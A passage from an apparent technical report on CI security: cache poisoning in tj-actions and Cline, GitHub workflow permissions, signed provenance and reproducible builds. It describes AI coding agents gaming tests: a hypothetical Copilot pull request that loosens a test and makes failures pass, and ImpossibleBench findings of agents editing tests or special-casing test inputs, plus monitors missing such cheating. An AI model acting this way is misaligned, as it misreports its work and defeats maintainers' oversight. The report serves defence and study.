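| Altered input | An action from another project | Files in the project's own cache |
| Name the job used | A version tag | A cache entry's name |
| Who could change the content | Anyone with write access to the action | Code in a less trusted job of the same project |
| What a full commit pin on actions would have done | Kept the old code | Left the cached files unprotected |

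A maintainer who reviewed the workflow files would have seen no changes in either case. Users of tj-actions relied on that project's security, often without knowing which other projects it depended on. Cline's maintainers relied on the separation between two of their own jobs, but those jobs shared a cache.

The same error could produce false test results for a coding agent. Suppose a project tests the agent's patches on new runners but restores the test program from a cache that the agent's own jobs can write to. An altered test program could then report a pass for every patch, even if it runs in a microVM.

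### Separate caches and short-lived keys

Cline's simplest fix was to remove caching from every workflow that handles publishing keys. Those jobs now take longer, but Khan thinks this is worthwhile because the integrity of the files in a release job matters more than a few minutes of build time. Integrity also matters more than speed in a job that decides whether an agent's patch passes.

Maintainers who want to keep caching can give trusted and untrusted jobs separate caches, or give untrusted jobs read-only access. Either measure protects only against files that pass through the cache. Jobs can also pass each other stored build results or container images, as OpenAI's agents passed notes through a package server, and someone has to find each of these channels.

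Cline has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Its publishing workflow now authenticates to npm through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for short-lived credentials, and each release has a signed record of the run that produced it. A short-lived credential stolen on 9 February would have expired by 17 February, so this change would probably have prevented the release of version 2.3.0.

Short-lived credentials would not stop altered code already running inside the publishing job. That code could use the credential while it's still valid, or change the package before the job publishes it. Short-lived credentials therefore don't replace a clean cache, and Cline needed both.

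Khan also recommends separate packages for test versions and ordinary releases. This would have limited the harm further, because a key stolen from the nightly job could have published only the nightly package.

### What immutable releases cover

GitHub lets a project make its releases *immutable*, so nobody can replace a release's files or move its tag after publication. If changed-files had turned this feature on beforehand, the attackers could not have moved the tags of its immutable releases. The feature does not lock short tags such as `v4`, which many actions deliberately move to each new update.

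Immutability would not have helped Cline's users, because published npm versions were already immutable. The attacker instead published a new version, and anyone who requested the newest version received it.

A waiting period covers some of this gap. If users install a new version only after it has been public for three days, they will avoid a bad release that its maintainers withdraw within eight hours. But the waiting period also delays security fixes, and it works only if somebody else discovers the problem in the meantime. It doesn't protect against a moved tag, because the version number doesn't change.

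### How much of GitHub's roadmap has shipped

In its March roadmap for Actions, GitHub (2026) admitted that the same workflow could run different code at different times. It planned to fix this, restrict workflows and their secrets more tightly, and monitor and limit runners' network activity.

The hosting company Canadian Web Hosting lists the planned dates in a table. According to a summary of a GitHub post, several measures were in place by July, including some that were not on the roadmap.

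| Planned feature | Planned general release | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Locked dependencies | After about 6 months | Available since 28 October 2026 |
| Rules on which workflows may run | After about 6 months | In GitHub's July list |
| Secrets limited to particular workflows or branches | After about 6 months | Not in the July list |
| Separate permission to manage secrets | After 3 to 6 months | Not in the July list |
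| Live records of what jobs do | After 6 to 9 months | Not in the July list |
| Firewall for outgoing connections | No date, preview after 6 to 9 months | Not in the July list |

Lockfiles arrived about a month later than planned. The July list also includes a read-only mode for the Actions cache, safer defaults for the action that fetches a project's code, and a waiting period for the bot that proposes updates. The read-only mode addresses Cline's problem if it applies to the less trusted job. Version 12 of npm no longer runs installation scripts by default. This would have stopped the script in Cline 2.3.0, though an attacker with the same token could have altered the program instead.

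Of the features missing from the July list, limited secrets would probably have helped most in the tj-actions case, because a job that only lists changed files rarely needs a cloud key. They would have helped Cline less, because its nightly job needed the publishing keys.

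## Who can change workflows, tests and runners in a GitHub repository

Anyone with ordinary write access to a project can usually edit its tests and workflows as well as its code, and so can change what its CI checks. They have permission to do this, unlike whoever published the unauthorised version of Cline, who had no right to use its npm token. Coding agents now propose such edits too, and in 2026 GitHub added settings that let projects test and approve an agent's changes with less human involvement.

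Suppose Copilot works on the Sphinx bug and opens a pull request with three changes:

- In the code, it removes the duplicate places with a set, but does not sort what remains.
- In the tests, it rewrites the one that keeps failing so that it accepts the places in any order.
- In the workflow, it adds a setting that makes the job count as successful even if a test fails.

The reported bug is gone, but the order of the places can now vary between builds, and the edits to the test and the workflow hide this.

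### Which version of the workflow runs

Every workflow lists the events that start it, usually `pull_request` for pull requests. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* explains that, for this event, GitHub combines the pull request with the branch it would change in a temporary *merge commit* and tests the result. This can catch a patch that works alone but breaks something another person has just merged. But the workflow file also comes from the merge commit, so the job runs the version Copilot edited.

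With the other trigger, `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow from the default branch, so Copilot's edit to the workflow has no effect. Projects use this trigger for jobs such as labelling outsiders' pull requests, which need more access than GitHub would give to an outsider's own code. But the job also fetches the code from the default branch unless the workflow requests something else, so it may not test the patch.

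| | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file | Merge commit, with Copilot's edit | Default branch, without the edit |
| Code and tests, by default | Merge commit | Default branch |
| Access if the pull request comes from a fork | A read-only token and no other secrets | The project's token and secrets |
| Access if it comes from the project's own branch | The project's token and secrets | The project's token and secrets |
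| What a green check proves about Copilot's patch | Very little, since failed tests no longer fail the job | Nothing, unless the workflow fetches the patch |

Copilot pushes to a branch in the project's own repository, so the limits on forks do not protect the project's secrets from Copilot's changes. Without the workflow edit, a green check under `pull_request` would show that the new code passes the new test, but not that it passes the test the maintainers wrote.

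Some developers want to run outsiders' code with access to secrets, for example because the tests need a private library, so they use `pull_request_target` and tell the workflow to fetch the pull request. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* shows why this is dangerous. In its example, the workflow comes from the trusted default branch and runs `make test`, but the file that defines this command comes from the pull request, so an outsider can decide what code runs with access to the project's secrets.

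The same example matters for test results, because a maintainer may protect the workflow file even though what its test command does is defined in another file that the agent can edit.

GitHub has tightened the rules for this trigger several times:

- Since 8 December 2025, the workflow always comes from the default branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains that it could previously come from another branch of the project, where an old version might still have a flaw that the maintainers had fixed elsewhere.
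- Version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the ready-made step that fetches a project's code, refuses common ways of loading a fork's code in these jobs. GitHub (2026) notes that pull requests from the project's own branches are unaffected, which includes Copilot's.
- A default policy blocks the trigger in public repositories that have no policy of their own. GitHub set 2 December 2026 as the date for enforcing it in repositories that already used the trigger. Administrators can still allow it.

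These changes protect secrets much more than they protect test results. None of them would stop Copilot's weakened test from passing.

Maintainers can also keep important secrets away from pull requests by storing them in a GitHub *environment*, a group of secrets and rules for a purpose such as publishing. Restricting the environment to the default branch blocks `pull_request` jobs, because they run on the merge commit, but still allows `pull_request_target` jobs. This is another reason to use `pull_request_target` sparingly.

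### What each actor can change

The table shows the usual permissions in a repository owned by an organisation, before branch rules restrict them. Organisations can also create custom roles with a different mix of permissions.

| Actor | Code, tests and workflows | Required checks | Secrets | Machine | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's coding agent | Edits them on its branch | No control | Uses those stored for agents, and others through a workflow that runs | Controls its own runner during the session | Adds output |
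| Contributor with write access | Edits them | No control | Uses them through a workflow | Chooses a runner in the workflow | Can delete them |
| Reviewer, as such | Approves or rejects edits | No control | No control | No control | No control |
| Repository administrator | Edits them | Sets the repository's own | Adds, replaces and deletes them | Adds runners for the repository | Can delete them |
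| Organisation owner | Edits them in every repository | Sets them for all repositories | Manages them for all repositories | Manages the organisation's runners | Can delete them |
| Runner administrator | Can alter the copies on the machine | No control | Can read those a job receives | Full control | Can alter output before GitHub receives it |
| GitHub, as CI provider | Stores them | Enforces them | Stores them | Controls the machines it hosts | Stores them |

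Code, tests and workflows share a column because write access normally covers all three. A contributor given write access to correct the documentation can also propose a weaker test, and can merge it if no rule prevents it. Most reviewers can do the same, since an approval generally counts towards the required number only if the reviewer has write access.

The administrator of an organisation's self-hosted runners is easy to overlook. This person may not have permission to edit the repository but could replace the test program on a runner, and the repository's history would not show the change. If a runner is reused between jobs, an earlier job can make similar changes. On GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan, organisation owners can let someone manage runners without giving them an owner's other powers. This is good practice, but that person can still falsify a test result.

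Since April 2026, organisation administrators have been able to choose Copilot's default runner and stop repositories from changing it, according to GitHub's *Organization runner controls for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Before that, each repository's setup file determined the runner. Locking the runner prevents a repository from moving the agent to an unsuitable machine, but it doesn't restrict whoever controls the chosen machine.

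An organisation that uses GitHub's own runners doesn't have to trust a runner administrator of its own. It already trusts GitHub with its code, secrets and logs, and must then trust GitHub with the machine too.

### Branch rules, code owners and required workflows

A *branch rule* sets conditions for changing a branch, such as two approvals before a merge. It can also name *required checks*, which are CI results that must be successful. If the check is a job in the project's own workflow, it guarantees only that a job with the right name reported success, not that the tests passed. In the Sphinx example, Copilot's workflow edit determines when that job reports success.

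To have the right people review such an edit, maintainers can list who is responsible for each part of the project in a `CODEOWNERS` file and set a branch rule that requires an owner's approval. GitHub reads this file from the branch that the pull request would change, so if Copilot's pull request removes an owner, the removal doesn't affect that pull request. It would affect later ones once merged, so the `CODEOWNERS` file needs an owner too.

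A newer rule names the required reviewers in the settings instead of a file. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) gives the example of requiring two approvals from a team for any change to workflow files. The feature became generally available in February 2026. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes it as an addition to `CODEOWNERS`, which remains useful for naming individuals and requesting optional reviews. With a rule covering Sphinx's workflow and test folders, reviewers would catch both of Copilot's suspicious edits if they read them carefully.

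Organisations can also require a whole workflow to succeed before anyone merges. GitHub's *Requiring workflows with rulesets now supports the pull_request_target trigger* (2023) lists three events that can start a required workflow, including both triggers above. An organisation can store the workflow in a separate repository, where an agent working on Sphinx can't edit it.

A required workflow would defeat Copilot's workflow edit but not its test edit. If the workflow runs the tests in the pull request, the weakened test will still pass. It therefore also has to fetch protected copies of the tests from the default branch or a separate repository. Even then, the agent's code could interfere with the test program while it runs, unless the grader is outside the test environment, as it is in SplitBench.

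Each of these rules can have a *bypass list*, which names accounts or roles that need not follow it. GitHub has let these lists include repository roles and organisation administrators, and each entry can be allowed to bypass the rule always or only through a pull request. The second option is safer because it leaves a pull request for others to examine.

A rule may also exist without being enforced. GitHub lets administrators disable rules, and Enterprise Cloud customers can run them in a trial mode that only reports what they would have blocked. Anyone who can read a repository can see its rules, so an outsider who relies on a project's test results can at least check whether the project requires them.

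### Approving an agent's workflow runs

When Copilot pushes a change, workflows do not run by default until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub treats Copilot here like an outside contributor to an open-source project, because a workflow may have access to tokens and secrets.

Nobody can see the CI results until someone has clicked the approval button. In March 2026 GitHub introduced an option that lets repository administrators turn off this requirement (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Human approval remains the default. GitHub warns that skipping it may allow unreviewed code from Copilot to gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

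Skipping the approval seems reasonable if a project's pull request workflows need no secrets and its job tokens are read-only. It is harder to justify if those workflows can publish a release, because a version Copilot edited could run before anyone had read it.

Whoever approves the run must decide whether the workflow is safe before there are any results to judge. GitHub advises reviewers to look especially closely at changes to workflow files. A reviewer who follows this advice would probably notice the setting that ignores failed tests, but might not open the test file, because it poses no obvious danger to the project's secrets.

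Administrators can also set *workflow execution protections*, which list who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. GitHub announced a preview in June (GitHub, 2026) and listed the feature as generally available by late September. By default, everyone with write access can start workflows. The protections can stop selected contributors, or Copilot, from doing so while still letting them propose code. But once a permitted person starts the job, it runs the workflow in the pull request, including any harmful edit.

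GitHub also holds some suspicious runs until a repository owner approves them (TechRepublic, *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*). The hold is meant to counter attackers who use stolen credentials to add malicious workflows. It is unlikely to catch a slightly loosened test, because that change looks like normal development.

Before Copilot requests a review, it runs the project's tests and GitHub's security tools, asks Copilot code review for comments and tries to fix any problems, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026). The security tools look for vulnerable code and leaked secrets, so they would not normally flag a weaker test. Repository administrators can turn GitHub's tools off.

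### Who can switch the controls off

| Control | Who can remove or avoid it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Branch rule or required reviewers | A repository administrator, or an organisation owner if the organisation set the rule | An audit log entry |
| Code-owner list | Anyone who can get a change to the file merged | A commit in the project's history |
| Required workflow in another repository | An organisation owner, or anyone who can change that repository | An audit log entry, or a commit in the other repository |
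| Any rule, for one merge | Someone on the bypass list | A merge without the usual approvals or checks |
| Human approval of Copilot's workflow runs | A repository administrator | Nothing in the project's Git history, because it is a setting |

Repository administrators appear often in this table, and in small projects the administrator is usually also the person who assigns work to the agent. Setting the most important rules at the organisation level prevents an administrator of one repository from removing them.

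Elastic, a security software company, publishes a detection rule called *GitHub Protected Branch Settings Changed* (2023) that searches GitHub's logs for changes to branch protection. To avoid false alarms from routine automation, it raises an alert only when the change comes from a browser or program that has not made such a change in the past seven days. But an administrator who changed one protection setting on Monday could weaken another on Wednesday from the same browser without triggering the alert.

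### ImpossibleBench: agents and contradictory tests

These controls would matter less if agents rarely tampered with tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents tamper by giving them tasks they could not complete honestly.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles. The team had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In one version of the benchmark, a single expected value is wrong. For example, a test might require 3 when the description implies 2. In the other version, the altered test keeps the correct check and adds an incompatible one, so no program can pass both without cheating.

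The agents could read and edit the tests. Their instructions told them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passed had therefore disobeyed these instructions, so the pass rate measures cheating. To check the altered SWE-bench tests, the team ran each one against the original fix and the unrepaired code, and discarded any test that either passed. This left 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 puzzles in each version.

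With one wrong value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the puzzles. With contradictory checks on the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%.

On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 often edited the tests too, but they also wrote code that detected a test's input, counted how often the test had called it, or returned an object that compared equal to anything. In a Sphinx task, GPT-4.1 wrote code that checked for an attribute name used in the test and returned the string needed to pass.

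Zhong and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce the cheating on SWE-bench tasks:

- Hiding the tests cut it to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.
- Making the tests read-only kept the agents' honest performance and stopped the edits. It worked especially well for Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing tests. It did not stop code written to recognise a test.
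- Giving agents a way to end the task and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Opus 4.1.
- Stricter instructions helped only modestly. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the contradictory tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one. On the puzzles, the wording had cut its rate from 92% to 1%.

The results are from 2025, and developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Although more capable models generally cheated more, current rates are not necessarily higher, because the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The comparison of file permissions will probably stay relevant for longer, because a read-only file blocks an edit whichever model attempts it.

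The cheating rate also counts both harmful behaviour and behaviour that a maintainer might welcome. In a task from the library scikit-learn, the altered test checked that two references to the same class were different. Sonnet 3.7 changed the test to check that they were the same and explained why in a comment. This broke its instructions, but its version of the test was right. Code that returns a false answer whenever it detects a test is much worse, because the code itself is wrong.

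### When an agent should edit a test

Programmers often change tests, as they did in every pull request that SWE-bench uses. If Sphinx's maintainers decided to list the most important places first, the test that expects them in sorted order would have to change. An agent that could not edit that test would have to leave the work unfinished or wait for a person to change it.

On the other hand, a test records what the maintainers want the program to do. An agent that can rewrite it freely controls both the work and the standard for judging it. The agent may rewrite a test without trying to deceive anyone. In the Sphinx example, it could reasonably infer from the bug report that only the duplicates matter and conclude that the test is too strict.

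A good compromise is to let agents edit ordinary tests but protect a small set of *acceptance tests*, which check the behaviour that users depend on. These tests would have their own folder, a named team would have to approve any change to them, and CI would always run the versions from the default branch. The set should be small because each deliberate change to protected behaviour has to wait for the team's approval. Protected tests can also become outdated, and an agent may then change correct code for the worse to make them pass.

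For the other tests, CI can run the old version of every edited test against the new code and show reviewers which ones fail. Some failures will be harmless, such as when the agent has renamed a function. For Copilot's pull request, reviewers would see that the old test fails when the places are out of order, and would know to ask whether the order matters. The maintainers should decide that, not the agent. CI should run the old test several times with different hash seeds, because the unsorted patch can pass by chance.

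ImpossibleBench also suggests giving agents an approved way to report that a test seems wrong. GPT-5 and o3 cheated much less when they had one. This option matters more as agents take over getting changes merged. GitHub's Agent Merge feature now has Copilot watch a pull request and fix whatever blocks it, including failing workflows. In ImpossibleBench, letting agents try again after a failure raised the average share of honest passes on SWE-bench from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

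### Two approvals from one person

If a developer asks Copilot to create a pull request, they can approve it, but GitHub does not count their approval towards the required number. This is sensible, because required approvals are meant to come from someone who judges the change separately from its author, and the developer chose the task and may have told Copilot how to solve it.

GitHub cannot reliably identify who controls an account. If Anna also controls a bot account with write access, she could use it to approve the change. The pull request would then show an approval from a second account, even though only Anna had made a decision. An attacker could supply that approval with a stolen maintainer account.

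The approver can now also be an AI model. Copilot's code reviews normally only comment on a change, but since September 2026 administrators have been able to let its approvals count towards the required number. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that the option is off by default. Enterprises and organisations can forbid it, and repository administrators can limit it to certain file paths. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot can also review pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent.

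The announcement of Copilot approvals doesn't exclude code that Copilot wrote. If GitHub lets Copilot approve its own code, Anna could ask Copilot for a change, and Copilot could write and approve it without a second person reading it. An organisation that relies on two-person review should test whether its settings allow this before enabling the option.

Even if a different model does the review, Anna may be able to influence it. Copilot's reviewer follows relevant instructions in `AGENTS.md` (GitHub, 2026). The file is meant for a project's conventions, but a sentence in it about the order of results could lead the reviewer to accept the weakened test. Anyone who can edit the file therefore has some control over an approver.

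Anna can also ask again. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, and she can then request a fresh review. Suppose that Copilot wrongly approves a certain kind of bad change 10% of the time. If its reviews were independent, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts would be

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

Repeated reviews by the same model are not really independent, because it may detect or miss the same problem every time. But Anna needs only one wrong approval, and the chance of getting at least one cannot fall with more attempts.

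There is some evidence that AI reviewers miss altered or evaded tests. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to detect cheating in the records of agents that had passed the impossible tasks. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, an agent had made Django prefer an outdated setting that it was supposed to replace, and the monitor accepted its explanation that this kept Django compatible with older code. These models are also from 2025, and they read the agents' full records instead of reviewing pull requests, so Copilot's error rate may be quite different.

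The file-path limits offer a practical compromise. Copilot could approve changes to documentation, for example, while changes to tests, workflows, `CODEOWNERS` and `AGENTS.md` always need approval from a person on a named team. Somebody has to check that the accounts on that team belong to different people, and that none of them directs the agent whose work they approve. The organisation should set the rule for those files, because otherwise Anna could remove it if she administers the repository.

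None of this helps much in a project with only one maintainer. Requiring two approvals may encourage the maintainer to create a second account, and outsiders would believe that someone else had checked the code. A single approval that everyone knows came from the author is less misleading. Larger organisations can separate the roles, but an organisation owner can still change the rules, approve the result and restore the rules afterwards.

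## Build provenance and independent rebuilding as checks on privileged actors

In December 2020, news broke that attackers had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds product that helps large companies and government agencies manage their networks. Investigators explained in January 2021 that the attackers had changed Orion's source code while the company's build system was compiling it, and had then changed it back.

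SolarWinds says attackers first broke into its development environment on 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021). They put a program on a build server that waited for an Orion build to begin. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains that the program then replaced one source file with a backdoored version and restored the original when the build ended. The program also checked that the replacement matched the file it expected, because a failed build would have led the developers to investigate.

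Reading every line in the repository would not have revealed the SolarWinds backdoor. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) note in *Attestable Builds* that only a forensic inspection of the build machines revealed it. By then SolarWinds had sent the altered update to its customers. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers seem to have continued the attack on only a few hundred of them.

A build machine could alter a test result in the same way, by swapping a test file during the run and restoring it afterwards. Repository reviews would not detect this, so other checks have to cover what happens on the machine. The build system can sign a record of what it did, someone else can repeat the work, or the work can run on hardware that protects it from the machine's operator.

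### Signed records and the SLSA levels

A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement of how, where and from what inputs a system produced a result. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard that grades such records. SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels:

| Level | Who produces the record | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nobody | Nothing |
| L1 | The build platform, possibly without a signature | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
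| L2 | A hosted build platform, which signs it | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hosted platform that also separates builds and keeps its signing key away from their steps | Tampering during the build |

Level 2 would not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the compromised server could have produced a validly signed record linking the clean commit to the altered program. Level 3 would have made the attack much harder, but its guarantee depends on the platform that signs the record. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) states that ordinary build records prove only "that some system made a statement".

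SLSA's build levels do not cover how source code is approved. Version 1.2 covers that in a separate track, whose third level requires continuously enforced technical controls. An organisation owner who switched off a branch rule for an hour to merge a change would presumably violate that requirement.

### What GitHub signs and what a verifier must check

GitHub's *artifact attestations* are signed records that link the digest of a finished file to a workflow run. A developer generates one by adding a step to the workflow. According to GitHub's *Artifact Attestations public beta* (2024), signing relies on Sigstore, an open-source project, so the developer doesn't have to manage signing keys.

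GitHub's *artifact attestations* page warns that creating attestations brings no security benefit unless somebody verifies them. According to slides from the developer conference FOSDEM, GitHub's verification command computes a file's digest, fetches the matching attestations, checks their signatures, and checks that the file came from the repository the user named. In one demonstration, the check failed because a shared workflow in a different repository had signed the file. In such cases, the user has to name the signer as well as the source repository.

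A careful verifier also checks:

- **The type of claim.** The command used to succeed if a file had any attestation at all, even one that only listed its components. As GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025) explains, it now looks for provenance unless the user requests another type.
- **The version of the workflow.** The manual page in Arch Linux's *gh attestation verify.1* includes an option that requires an exact workflow digest. A verifier who does not use it accepts any version.
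- **The machine.** Another option, listed in ManKier's *gh-attestation-verify*, rejects records from self-hosted runners, whose administrators could have replaced the test program.

Private repositories use GitHub's own copy of Sigstore, which has no *transparency log*, a list of records that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. Outsiders therefore cannot check a private project's attestations against a public list.

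The in-toto framework, an open framework for signed statements about software, has a separate format for test results. SLSA's provenance uses the same outer structure. A test-result record uses a digest to identify what the job tested, and has fields for the overall result, the names of the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings, a web address, and the configuration. The configuration field can hold the digests of the workflow, the image and the tests.

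The test job fills in these fields itself, so a valid signature proves only that a particular job reported a pass, not that the code passed.

GitHub advises against signing frequent builds that are only for automated testing. This makes sense for everyday CI, where nobody would verify the thousands of signed records. But a published benchmark score, or a test result that decides whether an agent's patch goes into a release, is worth signing because other people rely on it.

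### An administrator changes the workflow

Suppose a company tests Copilot's unsorted patch for the Sphinx bug and signs the result. It keeps the test workflow in a separate repository because on GitHub the workflow's digest is the hash of the commit that contains it. If the workflow were stored with the code, every change to the code would change the digest.

The first run fails, correctly. An administrator then edits the workflow so that the job reports a pass even if a test fails, and runs it again. With shortened, invented digests, the two records look like this:

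| | First run | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Commit with the patch | `3f8a` | `3f8a` |
| Workflow | `b21c` | `e907` |
| Image | `77d0` | `77d0` |
| Tests | `c4e5` | `c4e5` |
| Result | Fail | Pass |
| Signature | Valid | Valid |

The second signature is valid because the signing service correctly recorded which workflow ran. A customer who checks only the signature and the repository's name will accept the false pass.

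To detect the change, the customer needs to know which workflow to expect. Let $c$, $w$, $i$ and $t$ be the recorded digests of the commit, workflow, image and tests, and let a star mark the values the customer expects. The customer should accept a pass only if the signature is valid and

$$(c, w, i, t) = (c^*, w^*, i^*, t^*).$$

Here $w^*$ is `b21c` and $w$ is `e907`, so the customer rejects the result.

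But if the expected digests are in a settings file that the same administrator can edit, the administrator can change $w^*$ to `e907` and the check will succeed. The result is then false even though the signature, all four digests and the comparison are correct.

Someone other than the administrator, such as the customer or a separate security team, therefore has to control the expected values and read each new version of the workflow before approving its digest. If they just copy the new digest from the latest signed record, the administrator still indirectly controls the expected values.

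Each legitimate change then takes longer because two people have to handle it. A company could reduce the work by keeping the test workflow short and moving unrelated jobs, such as publishing documentation, into other workflows.

### Independent rebuilding

Another check is to have someone else build the same program. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), defines a build as reproducible if anyone can create bit-for-bit identical files from the same source code, which usually also requires knowing the build environment and instructions. The entry calls a build *verified* only after an independent party has reproduced it.

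An independent rebuild could have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor. If the company had made Orion's build reproducible and repeated it on a clean machine, the result would have differed from the program it shipped. Customers could not have done this because they did not have the source code.

Making a build reproducible can take years. The output of compilers and packaging tools often depends on the time, the folder's name or the order in which the disk lists files. Debian, a large collection of Linux software, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image, according to Hugenroth and colleagues. The share of its packages that could not be reproduced fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release.

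The Go programming language shows that builds can be made reproducible. Its developers removed ten sources of variation, and since August 2023 its compiler and tools have come out identical whichever operating system they are built on. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that Andrew Ayer has independently checked more than 2,672 of these builds and that every one matched.

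The Apache Software Foundation requires projects that build and sign releases on CI to have reproducible builds. It recommends repeating the build on infrastructure that different people manage, since two machines under the same administrator could have the same malicious change.

When independent builds match, it is very unlikely that one build machine altered the program. The program may still be unsafe, because the builders may all have started from the same malicious input. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, the harmful file was in the source archive given to packagers but not in the public repository. Anyone who rebuilt the program from that archive would have included the harmful file.

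A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of $k$ independent builders has a probability $q$ of producing the attacker's version, and the shared input is malicious with probability $s$. The chance that all of them agree on a malicious program is

$$P = s + (1-s)\,q^k.$$

If $q$ is 5% and $s$ is 1%, a single builder produces a malicious program about 6% of the time. With three builders, the chance of a unanimous malicious result falls to 1.01%. Ten builders would hardly lower it further, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared input.

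The compiler is also a shared input. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a malicious compiler that adds a backdoor to the programs it compiles, including new copies of itself, even when its own source code is clean. David Wheeler later proposed a test for this that uses a second compiler, but someone has to obtain one they can trust.

### Retesting an agent's patch

An agent's run is seldom reproducible in this sense, because even an unchanged agent gives different results from run to run. A different patch on the second run is therefore not evidence of tampering.

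The patch from the first run, however, is a fixed file, and anyone who has it can test it again. For the Sphinx bug, an independent tester would:

1. obtain the patch, the original commit, the image and the tests, and compare them with the published digests;
2. apply the patch to a clean copy of the project on a machine that the first evaluator does not control;
3. run the tests with their own workflow, several times and with different hash seeds;
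4. compare the verdict on each test with the published one.

The tester compares verdicts rather than logs because logs usually contain times and other details that differ between runs. In the example above, the retest would expose the administrator's false pass even if nobody had recorded the old workflow's digest, because the tester does not use the administrator's workflow.

A retest also costs much less than a new run of the agent, since it needs no language model.

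The verdicts can differ even if the first evaluator didn't cheat, because the same patch can get different results on two machines that nobody has tampered with, as happened on the Django task that Ding and colleagues retested. The testers would need to compare logs and find the cause before accusing anyone.

A patch may still be deceptive even if both testers reach the same verdict. They are testing the same patch, so if it fakes the test results, it will fool both when they use the same weak grader. A second tester adds much more by using a grader that the patch cannot influence, as in SplitBench, or at least by writing some of their own tests.

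Retesting also cannot show whether the agent found the fix online, whether a person helped, or how many times the evaluator ran the agent. If an evaluator runs an agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified and publishes only the best score, that score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, assuming roughly normally distributed scores and the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. A retest will still confirm the score because every patch behind it is genuine.

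Signed records can help expose selective reporting. If the evaluation system enters each run in a public log when the run starts, readers of a report on one run can see that there were ten and ask about the other nine. However, the evaluator must have no way to run the agent outside the logged system, and someone other than the evaluator must verify this.

### Attestable Builds

Some processors can run a virtual machine in a *trusted execution environment*, which encrypts the machine's memory so that the host computer's operator cannot read or change it with ordinary software. The hardware also computes a digest, called a *measurement*, of what the virtual machine loads at start-up, and can sign a statement containing that measurement.

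Hugenroth and colleagues use this to show that a program came from a particular version of its source code:

1. The host starts a new protected machine from a public image, and the hardware measures the image.
2. A trusted program inside, the *Enclave Client*, starts a sandbox for the build.
3. The sandbox downloads the project and reports the commit's hash. The Enclave Client stores this hash and accepts no replacement.
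4. The project's build steps run in the sandbox. From this point the Enclave Client treats everything in the sandbox as untrusted.
5. The sandbox reports the digest of the finished program.
6. The hardware signs a statement with the image's measurement, the commit hash and the program's digest. The statement goes into a public log.

The inner sandbox is necessary because the hardware measures the machine only at start-up and does not detect whether a build script later takes over the program that keeps the record.

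The prototype runs on Amazon's protected machines and works with GitHub Actions. Developers typically had to change fewer than ten lines of a workflow. Because this method does not require identical output, the prototype also built five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible.

Hugenroth and colleagues built eleven projects in a row, including the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler. The builds took 1 hour 22 minutes without protection and 1 hour 34 minutes with it, or 14% longer. With gVisor as a stronger inner sandbox, they took 2 hours 14 minutes, or 62% longer than without protection. Starting the protected machine added about 42 seconds to each build.

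Those 42 seconds add little to a Clang build, which takes about an hour. But starting a new protected machine for each of 500 short test runs would add almost six hours of machine time. An evaluator could shorten the wait by running the tests in parallel, and could avoid most of the wait by starting machines in advance.

Users of this system no longer have to trust the CI service or the cloud provider, but they still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, the public image and the Enclave Client. Researchers have broken the integrity protection of some of these processors, including AMD's. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that an attacker using such a flaw has to act during the build, and that the signed statement includes the firmware version, so users can later reject programs built on vulnerable machines. They also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols,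 but this proof assumes the hardware works.

Reproducible builds can reduce dependence on any one manufacturer. If protected machines from three manufacturers build the same program and the outputs match, only one of the manufacturers has to be trustworthy, and the user does not need to know which one. Matching outputs would not reveal a malicious input that all three builds share.

Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that the same method could certify test results and benchmark scores, but they did not try this, and it would require a design change. The Enclave Client can accept the program's digest from an untrusted sandbox because users later check it against the file they receive. Users have no similar way to check a reported pass, so an agent's patch running in the sandbox could falsely report one. The program that decides the verdict would have to run outside the sandbox, as the Oracle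 does in SplitBench.

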